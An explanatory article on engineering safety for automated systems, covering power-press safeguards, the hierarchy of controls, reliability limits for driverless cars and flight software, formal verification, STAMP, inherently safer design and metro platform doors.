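# Making automated systems safe through their environment, procedures and redundancy

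## What are the different ways to make an automated system safe?

An automated system carries out a task with little moment-to-moment control by a person. Examples include industrial presses, driverless trains, cars that steer themselves and AI models that run code. The people who build or run these systems can make them safer in three broad ways. They can improve the component that acts, where a component is any part that can fail or err, such as a sensor, a program, an AI model or a human operator. They can change the operating environment, which is the system's physical, digital and social surroundings. Or they can add procedures and backups that catch errors before they do harm.

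Engineers compared these routes long before driverless cars existed. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) traces the field of system safety to American aerospace engineers of the 1950s, who were trying to manage the complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. The field's central terms have narrower meanings than in ordinary speech.

### Safety and reliability

Leveson defines a failure as the inability of a component or system to perform its intended function. Reliability is the probability that the component or system meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, which are unplanned losses that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to an accident when the surroundings are unfavourable. For example, toxic gas escaping from a chemical plant is a hazard, and it leads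 to an accident if people are downwind. Leveson calls a state a hazard only if the system never needs to enter it. Any aircraft in the air could crash, but aircraft have to fly, so the hazard for air traffic control is two aircraft being closer together than the minimum separation.

A system can be reliable but unsafe. When the Mars Polar Lander deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, so the onboard software shut down the engines too early and the spacecraft crashed. The legs and the software had both worked to specification, so making either of them more reliable would not have prevented the crash.

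A system can also be safe but unreliable. A lift that halts at the slightest fault strands its passengers without hurting them. Sometimes reliability and safety conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the damage worse. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with machine-learned parts, takes this example from Leveson and adds a relief valve, which releases the gas early enough that even thinner walls are sufficient. The chapter similarly says that developers should assume a machine-learned model will sometimes be wrong and design the rest of the system to handle its mistakes.

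### One press, five routes

A mechanical power press shapes metal by driving an upper die down onto a lower one. Workers who feed it by hand reach between the dies, into the "point of operation", where the upper die can come down on their hands. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates these machines in detail, and its *Mechanical power presses* includes some version of every route to safety.

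The cheapest way to start is to train the operator better. OSHA requires employers to teach a safe method before the work begins and to supervise its use afterwards. Training doesn't make the press's slide any less dangerous, so the operator has to pay attention on every stroke.

A better sensor takes some of that load away. A light curtain, for instance, stops the slide when a hand breaks its beam. But detecting the hand is only half of the job, because the slide must also stop before the hand arrives. OSHA assumes that a hand moves at 63 inches per second and sets the minimum distance between the sensing field and the dies accordingly:

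*distance = 63 inches per second × stopping time of the press*

A press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs its light curtain at least 12.6 inches from the point of operation. If the brake wears and the stopping time doubles, a hand can reach that point before the press stops, even if the sensor works perfectly. Where workers' hands enter the point of operation, OSHA therefore also requires a monitor that blocks the next stroke once the brake has become too slow for the distance.

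An interlock is a device that makes a dangerous action impossible until some condition holds. On a press, it ties a movable guard to the clutch, so that the clutch cannot engage while the guard is open. This protection does not depend on detecting a person or on the worker's attention. It is less convenient, however, because OSHA forbids workers to feed the press by hand through the guard's movable section. OSHA's *Safeguarding Equipment and Protecting Employees from Amputations* (2007) says guards are usually preferable to other methods, but also warns that employees may override a safeguard that interferes with the machine's operation.

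A guard may not protect workers during repairs and die changes, so they use lockout, which means cutting the power and padlocking the switch. The press rule requires a main switch that can be locked only in the "off" position. Lockout is still a procedure, and it protects only the people who carry it out. OSHA exempts some small, routine jobs, such as freeing a jam during production, if the employer protects the worker effectively in another way.

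The fifth way is redundancy, which is having more than one means of doing a job so that one failure does not cause harm. For example, a system can have a second sensor in case the first one fails. This works to the extent that the two sensors do not fail together.

An accident in the area of OSHA's Omaha office shows that combining these measures does not always prevent injury. OSHA's *Hazards Associated with the "Unintended (Double) Cycling" of Mechanical Power Presses* (2010) describes a 60-ton press with a presence sensor and a two-hand control, which starts a stroke only when the operator presses two buttons at once. The control was mounted 22 inches from the dies, which by OSHA's formula is far enough for any stopping time under about 0.35 seconds. A worker reached in without hand tools to clear jammed material, the press made an unintended second stroke, and the worker lost three fingers.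 The two-hand control could not help, because it only prevents people from starting a stroke with a hand in the way. The sensor should have helped, but the employer had wired it according to an incorrect schematic supplied with it.

A second sensor of the same make, wired from the same drawing, would presumably have been just as useless. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several redundant parts fail for one shared reason. According to the bulletin, a simple rule against putting hands in the danger zone would have turned the amputation into a near miss if the worker had followed it.

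### The hierarchy of controls

One accident is a poor guide to which safety measure to adopt first. Safety professionals use a general ranking called the hierarchy of controls. The version in *Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US government's research institute for occupational safety, has five levels. The press examples here illustrate each level.

| Level, from most to least preferred | What it does | On a press |
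|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Removes the hazard at its source | A die opening of a quarter of an inch or less, for which OSHA requires no guard |
| Substitution | Replaces the source with a safer one | A press that can stop mid-stroke, in place of one that cannot |
| Engineering controls | Keep the hazard from reaching the worker | Fixed guard, interlocked guard, light curtain |
| Administrative controls | Change how people work | Training, lockout, a rule that workers free jams with hand tools |
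| Personal protective equipment | Shields the worker from what remains | Gloves, which do little against a 60-ton press |

The order reflects how much each level depends on people. Elimination, substitution and engineering controls work, in NIOSH's words, "without significant human interaction". Administrative controls and protective equipment need continuing effort from workers and supervisors, and stop working when that effort lapses. Cost also affects the choice. Elimination and substitution may be the cheapest options while a process is being designed and among the hardest to adopt once it is running. Engineering controls can cost more initially than administrative controls or protective equipment, but tend to cost less to operate, especially when they protect many workers.

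Of the two alternatives to a perfect component, changes to the surroundings rank in the upper part of NIOSH's five-level hierarchy of controls, and procedures rank fourth. Improvements to the component itself rank at different levels. A better sensor is an engineering control, but NIOSH classifies training, which improves a human component, as an administrative control.

Redundancy has no level of its own, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, put it near the bottom, counting redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most costly approaches to safe design. They prefer eliminating hazards, removing needless complexity and fitting interlocks. They cite Leveson's earlier textbook for this judgement, so it is more an experienced engineer's opinion than a measurement.

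Measurements support the upper part of the ranking. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies covering 120 attempts to prevent workplace accidents. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches did, particularly when they worked without anyone at the workplace having to decide to use them. Safety training was ineffective on its own. Combined programmes had moderate to strong effects, especially when they included engineering controls. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and the search for them ended in July 2015. The review did not measure injuries avoided per dollar, so the ranking is well supported as an order of effectiveness but much less so as a guide to spending.

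Regulators do not always insist on the top level either. Oregon OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, records that federal OSHA once had an absolute "no hands in die" requirement for presses. The federal agency kept the idea as a goal for industry but dropped the requirement in favour of a single safeguard that the employer designs, installs and maintains properly, with supervision of its use.

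### Blaming people and redesigning systems

The preference for installing guards rather than urging people to be careful also appears in the study of human error. In *Human error*, written for doctors, the psychologist James Reason (2000) contrasted two responses to mistakes. People who take the person approach look for the cause in the individual's forgetfulness, carelessness or poor motivation, and respond with posters, retraining, discipline and yet another procedure. Those who take the system approach expect people to err, treat each error as a consequence of earlier conditions, and ask why the defences failed.

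The person approach, which blames individuals for errors, overlooks that the best people sometimes make the worst errors and that the same circumstances tend to provoke the same error in different people. In aviation maintenance, investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. If that figure is even roughly typical, discipline can address only a small share of errors. Reason recognized that the approach still appeals to people because blame is emotionally satisfying and suits managers and lawyers.

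In Reason's best-known image, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices momentarily line up. Some holes come from active failures, the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, which designers, managers and procedure writers create and which can lie dormant for years. On the Nebraska press, the reach into the dies was the active failure. The faulty schematic and an earlier misdiagnosis were latent conditions. When the press double-cycled four days before the accident, maintenance staff blamed a timer, replaced it and put the machine back to work. Latent conditions matter for prevention because people can find and repair them beforehand, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

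The cheese image describes defence in depth, the practice of using several successive safeguards, each meant to stop what the others miss. Reason lists engineered layers, such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, as well as layers made up of people or procedures. The image doesn't show how many layers a system needs, and it can obscure the fact that adding one can do harm. Dulac and colleagues recall that in 1966, at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

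Researchers also disagree about what keeps well-defended organisations safe. Reason attributed the low accident rates of air traffic control, nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers to a culture preoccupied with failure and to staff who adapt to events. Dulac and colleagues reply that air traffic control is safe because its designers built slack into it, by dividing the airspace into sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake in time. If so, much of the safety credited to vigilant staff comes from their surroundings. Both explanations could be true of the same control room, and the cases cited do not distinguish between them.

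### Somewhere safe to stop

Any measure that works by interrupting the machine requires a safe state, a condition the system can fall back to without causing harm. Koopman and Wagner, in *Transportation CPS Safety Challenges*, compare the safe states of different vehicles. Trains and lifts can stop, so their designers install duplicate computers that check each other and shut the system down when they disagree. Any further backup computers on a railway are there to keep the service running. An aircraft in flight must keep working until it can land, which is one reason airliners have at least two engines. Cars fall in between, because stalling the engine is safe much of the time, but not while the car is accelerating onto a highway with no shoulder.

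An automated system is easier to protect if it has a safe state, because the backup then only has to detect a problem and stop the system. Otherwise, the backup has to take over the system's job.

Some mechanical power presses can stop partway through a stroke, and others cannot. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses » Mechanical Full Revolution* describes a clutch that, once tripped, cannot disengage until the slide has almost completed its stroke. OSHA's *Mechanical Power Presses » Mechanical Part Revolution* describes one that can disengage at any point. OSHA bans presence sensors on full-revolution presses because the press could not stop when a sensor detected a hand. These presses may still have a two-hand trip, but the buttons must be far enough from the dies that the dies close before a hand can reach them. For a clutch with one engaging point, the required distance is based on the time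 the crankshaft takes to make one and a half turns. At one turn per second, that is 1.5 seconds, which requires a distance of 94.5 inches, or nearly eight feet. A part-revolution press that stops in 0.2 seconds needs about one foot.

Which state is safe can also depend on the moment. A software lock that protects an aircraft in flight can endanger it on landing. In 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. To keep the reverse thrusters from deploying in flight, its software locked the braking system until sensor readings met its criteria for a landing. Because the wheels were hydroplaning, the readings did not meet the criteria, and the pilots could not brake in time to avoid a bank at the end of the runway. Leveson counts the lock among the factors in the crash.

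A fair comparison of safety measures therefore has to count the hazards each one introduces as well as those it removes. Risk is usually defined as the likelihood of an accident multiplied by the severity of the harm. Suppose a system already has some safeguards, and a fixed budget must cover both buying and maintaining any new measure against one hazard. The money could be spent on improving a component, changing its surroundings, or adding a procedure or a backup. Which of these would reduce risk the most?

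## Why not make the component or the operator good enough?

Improving the component initially seems the most attractive of these options. A car that drives well on any road needs no special lanes, and pedestrians don't have to change their habits for it. Its maker can improve it alone, whereas changing the surroundings requires consent and money from road authorities, employers or neighbours. If the component is a program, its maker can also apply one fix to every copy at almost no extra cost, while a new guardrail protects only one bend.

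Human operators are harder to improve, because nobody can copy one driver's skill into another. Dyreborg and colleagues found that safety training alone did not reduce injuries at work. Human drivers are also safer than their reputation suggests. In *We Need Smarter Driverless Vehicle Regulations*, published in Scientific American, the engineer Steven Shladover calculates that Americans have about one fatal crash per 3.6 million hours of driving, or 411 years of nonstop driving. US road deaths fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Driving to Safety*, a RAND study by Kalra and Paddock (2016), attributes much of that decline to better vehicle design.

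### Engines that can cross an ocean

Improving the component clearly worked for aircraft engines. From 1953, US rules generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an airport, because the piston engines of the time often failed. Jet engines were far more reliable. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let approved twin-engine jets fly up to 120 minutes from an airport, and it later raised the limit to 180 minutes, which opened most ocean routes. For the 180-minute limit, the FAA looks for no more than about one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 engine hours.

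On a ten-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 20 hours. At a rate of one shutdown per 50,000 engine hours, the chance that one shuts down is 20 in 50,000, or 1 in 2,500. If the aircraft is then three hours from an airport, the chance that the other engine also stops before landing is 3 in 50,000. Multiplying the two gives roughly one double shutdown in 40 million flights. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not change the chance of the other. They may not be, because a shared cause such as contaminated fuel could stop both engines.

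The engine makers had two advantages. Airlines fly enough hours to directly measure a rate of one shutdown in 50,000 hours, and no single engine had to be nearly perfect, because if one shut down, the plane could reach an airport on the other. A driving program that has to match human drivers by itself must meet a much harder target.

### How far must a driverless car drive?

Suppose that a car has the same small probability *p* of causing a death in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is

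*(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)*

To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, the car has to drive so far that a car with rate *p* would have had only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. Setting *e^(−pn)* equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

*n = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p*

American drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles gives a *p* of 0.0000000109 and an *n* of about 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

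These figures are minimums. A developer who wants to measure the death rate to within 20%, rather than only set an upper limit on it, needs to observe about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock give the following distances for three claims, each with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than this, after a test without any such event | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
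| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% better than human drivers' (with an 80% chance that the test detects the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Injuries and crashes are common enough to measure. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, therefore argued on a mailing list for safety engineers that crashes may be a better measure of safety than deaths. Seat belts and airbags keep many crashes from becoming fatal, and driverless cars will still have them. Using crashes works if driverless cars have the same mix of mild and severe crashes as human drivers. A car that avoids most minor bumps but occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian at high speed would have a better record on crashes than on deaths.

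Larger fleets can also cover the required miles faster. Google had 55 test cars when Kalra and Paddock wrote, and its successor Waymo now runs thousands of driverless taxis. At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, but the 11 billion miles would still take 17 years.

Software updates cause a further problem, because the formula holds only if *p* stays the same throughout the test. *p* may change with each new version of the driving program, or when the same version drives in a new city. If the developer of those 3,000 cars released a new version every month, each version would drive about 55 million miles. Even if a version killed no one over that distance, the developer could conclude only that its death rate was below about 5.5 per 100 million miles, five times the human rate. The developer can use evidence from older versions only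 if it has some other reason to believe that the update did not make the car more dangerous.

Statisticians can allow for such reasons. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to the same mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock treat a car's mileage as the only thing known about it. In practice developers take many precautions first, and the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence they already have. The writer's research group has extended this reasoning to changes in a car or its use. But strong claims are still hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence the developer can justify before the driving starts.

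### Software that must almost never fail

The requirement is even stricter for software that controls an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a typical target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

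Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement is too slow a way to reach the aviation target, because each remaining bug appears more rarely than the one before. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers repeatedly ran a program until it failed and then repaired it. The program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 at the first step in the data to 0.0026 at the third and 0.0008 at the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but at ten inputs per second the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

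The limit is less severe for systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. An emergency shutdown system that responds to a few events a year is therefore a better candidate for such testing than a flight controller that acts ten times a second.

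### Proof in place of testing

With formal verification, engineers do not have to wait for rare failures. They write a mathematical specification of what a program must do, then prove that the program meets it for every permitted input. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to the machine. Its original proof covered about 8,700 lines of code and took about 20 person-years.

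In August 2026 Proofcraft, a company that maintains the proofs for the seL4 kernel, completed a proof that on 64-bit Arm processors the kernel prevents an application from learning information without authorisation. An attack on a minor application therefore cannot spread through the kernel to a critical one, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. The project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). In November 2026, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove key security properties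 of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol (*AlphaProof Code*), and the agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof.

Nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning in such a project. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof, so a model that writes nonsense has to try again.

People do have to trust everything the proof assumes, including the machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists hardware that works as advertised, correct handling of the processor's caches, and about 1,200 lines of start-up code that the proof doesn't cover. Researchers can shorten such lists. For seL4, they once had to trust the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, but an automatic tool now checks its output.

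The theorem is also limited in scope. Claude's proofs cover 239 test programs built from the 123 libraries. They show that, in a model of one type of processor running Linux, each program exits without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. A library could still return a wrong answer and satisfy the theorem.

Proofs can also restrict how people use the component. Until June 2026, developers who wanted seL4's proven barrier against information leaks had to set each group of applications' share of processor time in advance and could not change it while the system ran. Proofcraft acknowledges that this made the protection hard to apply in practice, and has since proved a more flexible version.

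Finally, the specification may be wrong. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) write that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but the Signal project supports their claim. Its millions of lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to get right.

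This is a serious obstacle for components that learn from data. Engineers can prove properties of the code that applies a car's brakes, but nobody has a mathematical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, add that developers seldom understand a learned model well enough to show how it will behave in every circumstance, so they can only test it from the outside. Bloomfield and Rushby think such testing gives very low confidence.

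### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Aviation has the longest experience with software that meets its specification. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its safety requirements. They trace accidents involving software to the requirements. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched up too steeply. Its designers had not properly allowed for this one sensor being wrong. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

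On the 737 MAX, a sensor gave false readings, but in the Warsaw A320 accident the braking logic did what its designers had specified. The specification addressed a real hazard, since a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aircraft after landing, can be fatal if it deploys in the air. In 1991 one deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people on board died.

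The A320's lock therefore released the reversers only once both main landing-gear legs carried enough weight. The spoilers, panels on the wings that press the aircraft onto its wheels, needed either the same weight or fast-spinning wheels. At Warsaw the pilots expected gusts from the side, so they approached faster than usual and with one wing low, but the wind had shifted behind them. One leg touched down about nine seconds before the other. During those seconds the weight condition was not met, and the hydroplaning wheels were not spinning fast enough to release the spoilers. By the time the spoilers and reversers deployed, too little runway was left to stop. Two of the 70 people on board died.

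More reliable parts would not have helped here or on the Mars Polar Lander. Leveson draws on accidents like this one for STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control instead of preventing failures. Her analysis starts with safety constraints, the conditions that must always hold. The A320 had at least two: the reversers must not deploy in the air, and they must deploy promptly on the ground. An accident happens when the system does not enforce such a constraint.

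A controller, which may be a person or a program, enforces constraints by acting on a process and receiving feedback about it. It chooses actions using a process model, its internal picture of the process's state. At Warsaw, the software's model represented the aircraft as airborne when it was already on the runway. The lander's software made the opposite error. Leveson distinguishes four ways a control action can be unsafe, shown here for an aircraft's reversers.

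| Unsafe control | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a necessary action | The reversers stay locked throughout the landing |
| It gives an action that causes a hazard | The reversers deploy in flight |
| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The reversers deploy when too little runway is left |
| It stops too soon or continues too long | Reverse thrust ends while the aircraft is still moving fast |

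The same analysis applies to organisations. Managers control engineers, and regulators control managers, by setting rules and budgets and receiving reports. An investigator using STAMP would ask why the designers expected both legs to touch down almost together, and whether they ever received reports of one-sided landings on wet runways.

STAMP produces a list of constraints and ways to violate them, without a probability for each, so engineers cannot use it alone to decide whether to spend money on a better sensor or a longer runway. After an accident, an analyst can nearly always name a constraint that was missing, so a harder test of the method is whether engineers using it find that constraint beforehand.

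### Is a better component still worth buying?

None of these arguments is a reason to stop improving components. Kalra and Paddock, and Butler and Finelli, describe limits on what people can demonstrate. A car can be safer than a human driver years before anyone can prove it. Kalra and Paddock warn that if such a car were rejected, people would keep dying in crashes it would have avoided.

Even if every recent aviation accident came from bad requirements, checking software against its requirements is probably still worth the effort. Aircraft makers spend heavily on code reviews and testing, which likely prevent most of the accidents that faulty code would otherwise cause. A company that skipped those steps would probably have accidents from both faulty code and bad requirements.

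The value of the next improvement depends on how good the component already is. In the data that Butler and Finelli used, the failure probability fell more than 300-fold between the first and third steps, but only about threefold between the third and the sixth. Bugs also took longer to find. At a failure probability of 0.1, testers need about ten inputs on average to see the next failure, and at 0.0008 they need about 1,250. Early repairs therefore usually achieve a lot for little effort, while late ones may take more effort than adding a barrier or a backup that deals with the same hazard.

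Whether a component is worth improving also depends on how many copies will be used. A $10 million software improvement costs $10 per car across a million cars, but $100,000 per car across a fleet of 100. A small operator may do better to restrict where its cars drive.

"Improving the component" can also mean giving it a better specification. Airbus could have reduced the danger at Warsaw by choosing different conditions for unlocking the reversers, though looser conditions might have made deployment in the air more likely. Removing the bank at the end of the runway would have involved no such trade-off, and would probably have reduced the harm from this overrun and any later one there, whatever its cause.

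## How does changing the operating environment remove hazards?

Many changes to the operating environment, like removing the bank at Warsaw, protect people even if nobody predicted the error. Designers can remove a hazard, keep people away from it, let a machine move only under set conditions, make its surroundings easier to read, or limit the energy of a collision.

### Removing the hazard

After a chemical plant exploded at Flixborough, England, in 1974, the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gave a lecture called "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2012), Kletz wanted companies to eliminate hazards where feasible instead of relying on safety systems and procedures to manage them. Engineers call this approach inherently safer design.

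A later AIChE article divides the approach into four concepts. A plant can hold less of a dangerous substance (minimization), replace it with a safer one (substitution), use it in a milder form (moderation), or have a simpler design with fewer opportunities for error (simplification). Dynamite is an early example of moderation, in which Alfred Nobel made nitroglycerine safer to handle by absorbing it in an inert material.

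The pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, needed minimization. It produced methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid, as an intermediate, which it then used up in making the final product. *Application of Inherently Safe Principles to Projects* (Hoff, 2023) describes how, in 1984, water got into one of the underground tanks where the plant stored the liquid and reacted with it. The reaction released a great deal of heat, and toxic vapour escaped through the devices that protected the tank from overpressure. Several other safety devices failed to limit the release. Estimates of the death toll range from 4,000 to 20,000.

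According to an episode about Kletz in Chemical Processing's *Fast Facts Podcast*, the plant stored the intermediate in tanks because it was convenient, but workers could have used it as the plant made it. The worst leak would then have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe instead of about a hundred tons from a tank. A hundred-ton leak would have been impossible, so nobody would have had to keep the other safety devices working to guard against one. Within a year of the disaster, many companies had reduced or eliminated their stocks of hazardous intermediates. Smaller stocks also need smaller equipment, which can make the safer plant cheaper.

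Removing the tank between two stages of production makes a plant less flexible, because both stages then have to stop when either is down for repairs. Companies can also move a hazard instead of removing it. If a factory cuts its stock of a chemical by ordering smaller deliveries more often, more tankers carry the chemical past people's homes.

A hazard can rarely be eliminated when it is inherent in what the machine is meant to do. A train has to move, and a moving train can kill people. Another of Kletz's maxims that Hoff quotes, "People who aren't there can't be killed," applies better to such hazards.

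### Trains with their own space

Metros run on tracks that no cars, cyclists or pedestrians are supposed to cross, which makes them much easier to automate than cars. On a fully automated line, trains start, stop, close their doors and deal with disruptions without any staff on board. The first such line opened in 1981. By the end of 2023, fully automated lines totalled 2,279 km in 60 cities, or 11% of the world's metro network, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by UITP, the international association of public transport.

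Copenhagen's metro is typical. Its control system has three parts, of which only automatic train protection is critical to safety, according to METRO Magazine. This part keeps other trains out of a section of track once a train has entered it, prevents trains from going too fast, and checks that their doors are closed before departure. At the underground stations, a glass wall with doors separates the platform from the track. The train stops with its doors opposite those in the wall, and both sets open together, as in a lift, according to Intelligent Transport's *Underground operations of the Copenhagen Metro*. The train never has to recognise a pedestrian, which is one of the hardest tasks for a driverless car.

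UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) reports that 77% of stations on fully automated lines have platform doors, as do 87% of those built in the preceding decade.

Hong Kong provides unusually good evidence of these doors' effect because only some of its stations got them. Between 2002 and 2005, the operator MTR added doors to all 30 of its underground stations, mainly to keep cool air in. Its eight elevated stations and the 22 stations of a second operator, KCRC, did not get doors. In *An economic evaluation of setting up physical barriers in railway stations*, Law and Yip (2011) counted the people who ended up on the tracks, by accident or in a suicide attempt, in the five years before 2002 and the five years after.

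| Network | Casualties, 1997–2001 | Casualties, 2003–2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR (doors at 30 of 38 stations) | 202 | 67 | −67% |
| KCRC (no doors) | 46 | 54 | +17% |

If casualties on MTR had risen as they did on KCRC, MTR would have had about 237 in the later period instead of 67. By that comparison, the doors prevented about 72%. The reduction was probably larger at platforms with doors, because the 67 include casualties at the eight open stations and at stations still waiting for doors. But the two networks serve different areas, and Law and Yip acknowledge that some unknown difference between them could explain part of the result.

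Most of the benefit came from preventing suicides. Suicide deaths on MTR fell from 38 to 8. Accidental falls dropped from 131 to 42, but none were fatal in either period. A better driving program could have prevented few of these deaths, since a train cannot stop within a few metres. An earlier study, *Evaluating the effectiveness of barrier installation for preventing railway suicides* by Law, Yip and colleagues (2009), found no significant shift of suicides to the open platforms, though its data were not enough to determine whether people turned to other methods.

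The results from Seoul are similar. *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides* (2016) used ten years of monthly data from 121 stations and estimated that the doors reduced suicides by 89%, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 97%. Full-height doors eliminated them, while half-height doors were less effective. City statistics in The Asia Business Daily's *20 Years of Seoul Subway Platform Screen Doors Installation* cover other deaths as well as suicides. The total averaged 37.1 a year from 2001 to 2009, when the city finished installing the doors, and 0.4 a year afterwards.

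It is less clear whether the doors are worth their price. Law and Yip put the discounted cost of Hong Kong's doors at US$238 million and estimated that they would save 3,053 years of healthy life over 25 years. That is about $77,900 per year of healthy life, slightly above the study's cost-effectiveness limit of $74,700, which was three times Hong Kong's GDP per person. Counting lost fares and passengers' time during disruptions lowers the figure to $65,400. Neither figure includes the savings on air conditioning or the trauma to train drivers and witnesses, so the doors were probably more cost-effective than the calculation suggests.

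Other cities may pay much more. TTC's *Platform Protection Program Update* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate of C$50 million per station for platform doors in Toronto, and C$2 million for guardrails, which do not fully keep people off the track. The doors also need automatic train control, and the operator would have to close stations or lines during installation.

### The hazards that platform doors added

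In May 2016, a train killed a 19-year-old mechanic who was repairing a platform door at Guui Station in Seoul. *Subway accident shows safety ignored* (Lee, 2016) reports that the four lines concerned had 7,700 doors and about 12,000 malfunction reports in 2014. Each door failed only about one and a half times a year, but mechanics had to handle more than 30 failures a day. The subcontractor assigned six mechanics to 49 stations, and its contract imposed penalties if they took more than an hour to arrive. The mechanic who died was working alone, although the guidelines called for at least two workers so that they could watch for trains.

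The doors kept passengers away from the trains, but the mechanics who repaired the doors depended on a procedure for their safety, and staff shortages and deadlines made it hard to follow. An interlock that kept trains out of the station while someone worked on the track side would have protected the mechanic even without a colleague present.

Passengers could also now be trapped in the gap between the platform doors and the train. In October of the same year, a departing train dragged and killed a man trapped there, as METRO Magazine's *Man dies after being trapped by subway doors* (2016) reports. A train with a driver and an open platform has no such gap, so a designer who studied only the old accidents could easily miss this hazard.

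The Asia Business Daily counts five deaths after Seoul installed the doors: three contract workers and two trapped passengers. It counts none since 2017, when the city stopped outsourcing repairs and improved the laser sensors that detect trapped passengers. Five deaths over several years are far fewer than 37 a year, so the doors clearly saved lives overall. But most of the five were probably avoidable at little cost if the planners had planned for maintenance and the gap in the original design.

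### Driverless lines without platform doors

London's Docklands Light Railway and most of Vancouver's SkyTrain network run without drivers and without platform doors. They protect people in different ways.

On Docklands trains, an attendant closes the doors and takes over during disruptions. Hulse (2017), in *Guideway Intrusion Detection Systems for Rail Transit*, notes that the attendant may not be in the front car and so may not see the platform edge as the train arrives. Cameras cover the platforms, and staff may be present at busy ones, but no system automatically detects a person on the track. The attendant can therefore do more to help a passenger caught in a door than one who has fallen in front of the train.

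SkyTrain does not need an attendant on each train, so it uses sensors to detect intrusions. On its Millennium Line, Hulse explains, one set of optical beams crosses the track and another set of sensors covers the platform edge. The system registers an intrusion and stops the train if an object blocks a track beam for one second and also triggers the edge sensors, or if it blocks a track beam for more than ten seconds. Requiring both signals for shorter blockages prevents some false alarms, but birds and plastic bags still cause others. TransLink's *How we fit new, longer trains into SkyTrain stations built 40 years ago* (2026) adds that trains in the area stay stopped until staff have checked the track.

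Detection has the same limit here as on a power press: the machine has to stop in time. Suppose a train enters a station at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, and brakes at 1.25 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is

*speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate) = 100 ÷ 2.5 = 40 metres*

Someone who falls onto the track 60 metres ahead of a train has a good chance of surviving. If the person is 20 metres ahead, the train is still moving at about 25 km/h when it reaches them, even if the sensors and brakes react instantly.

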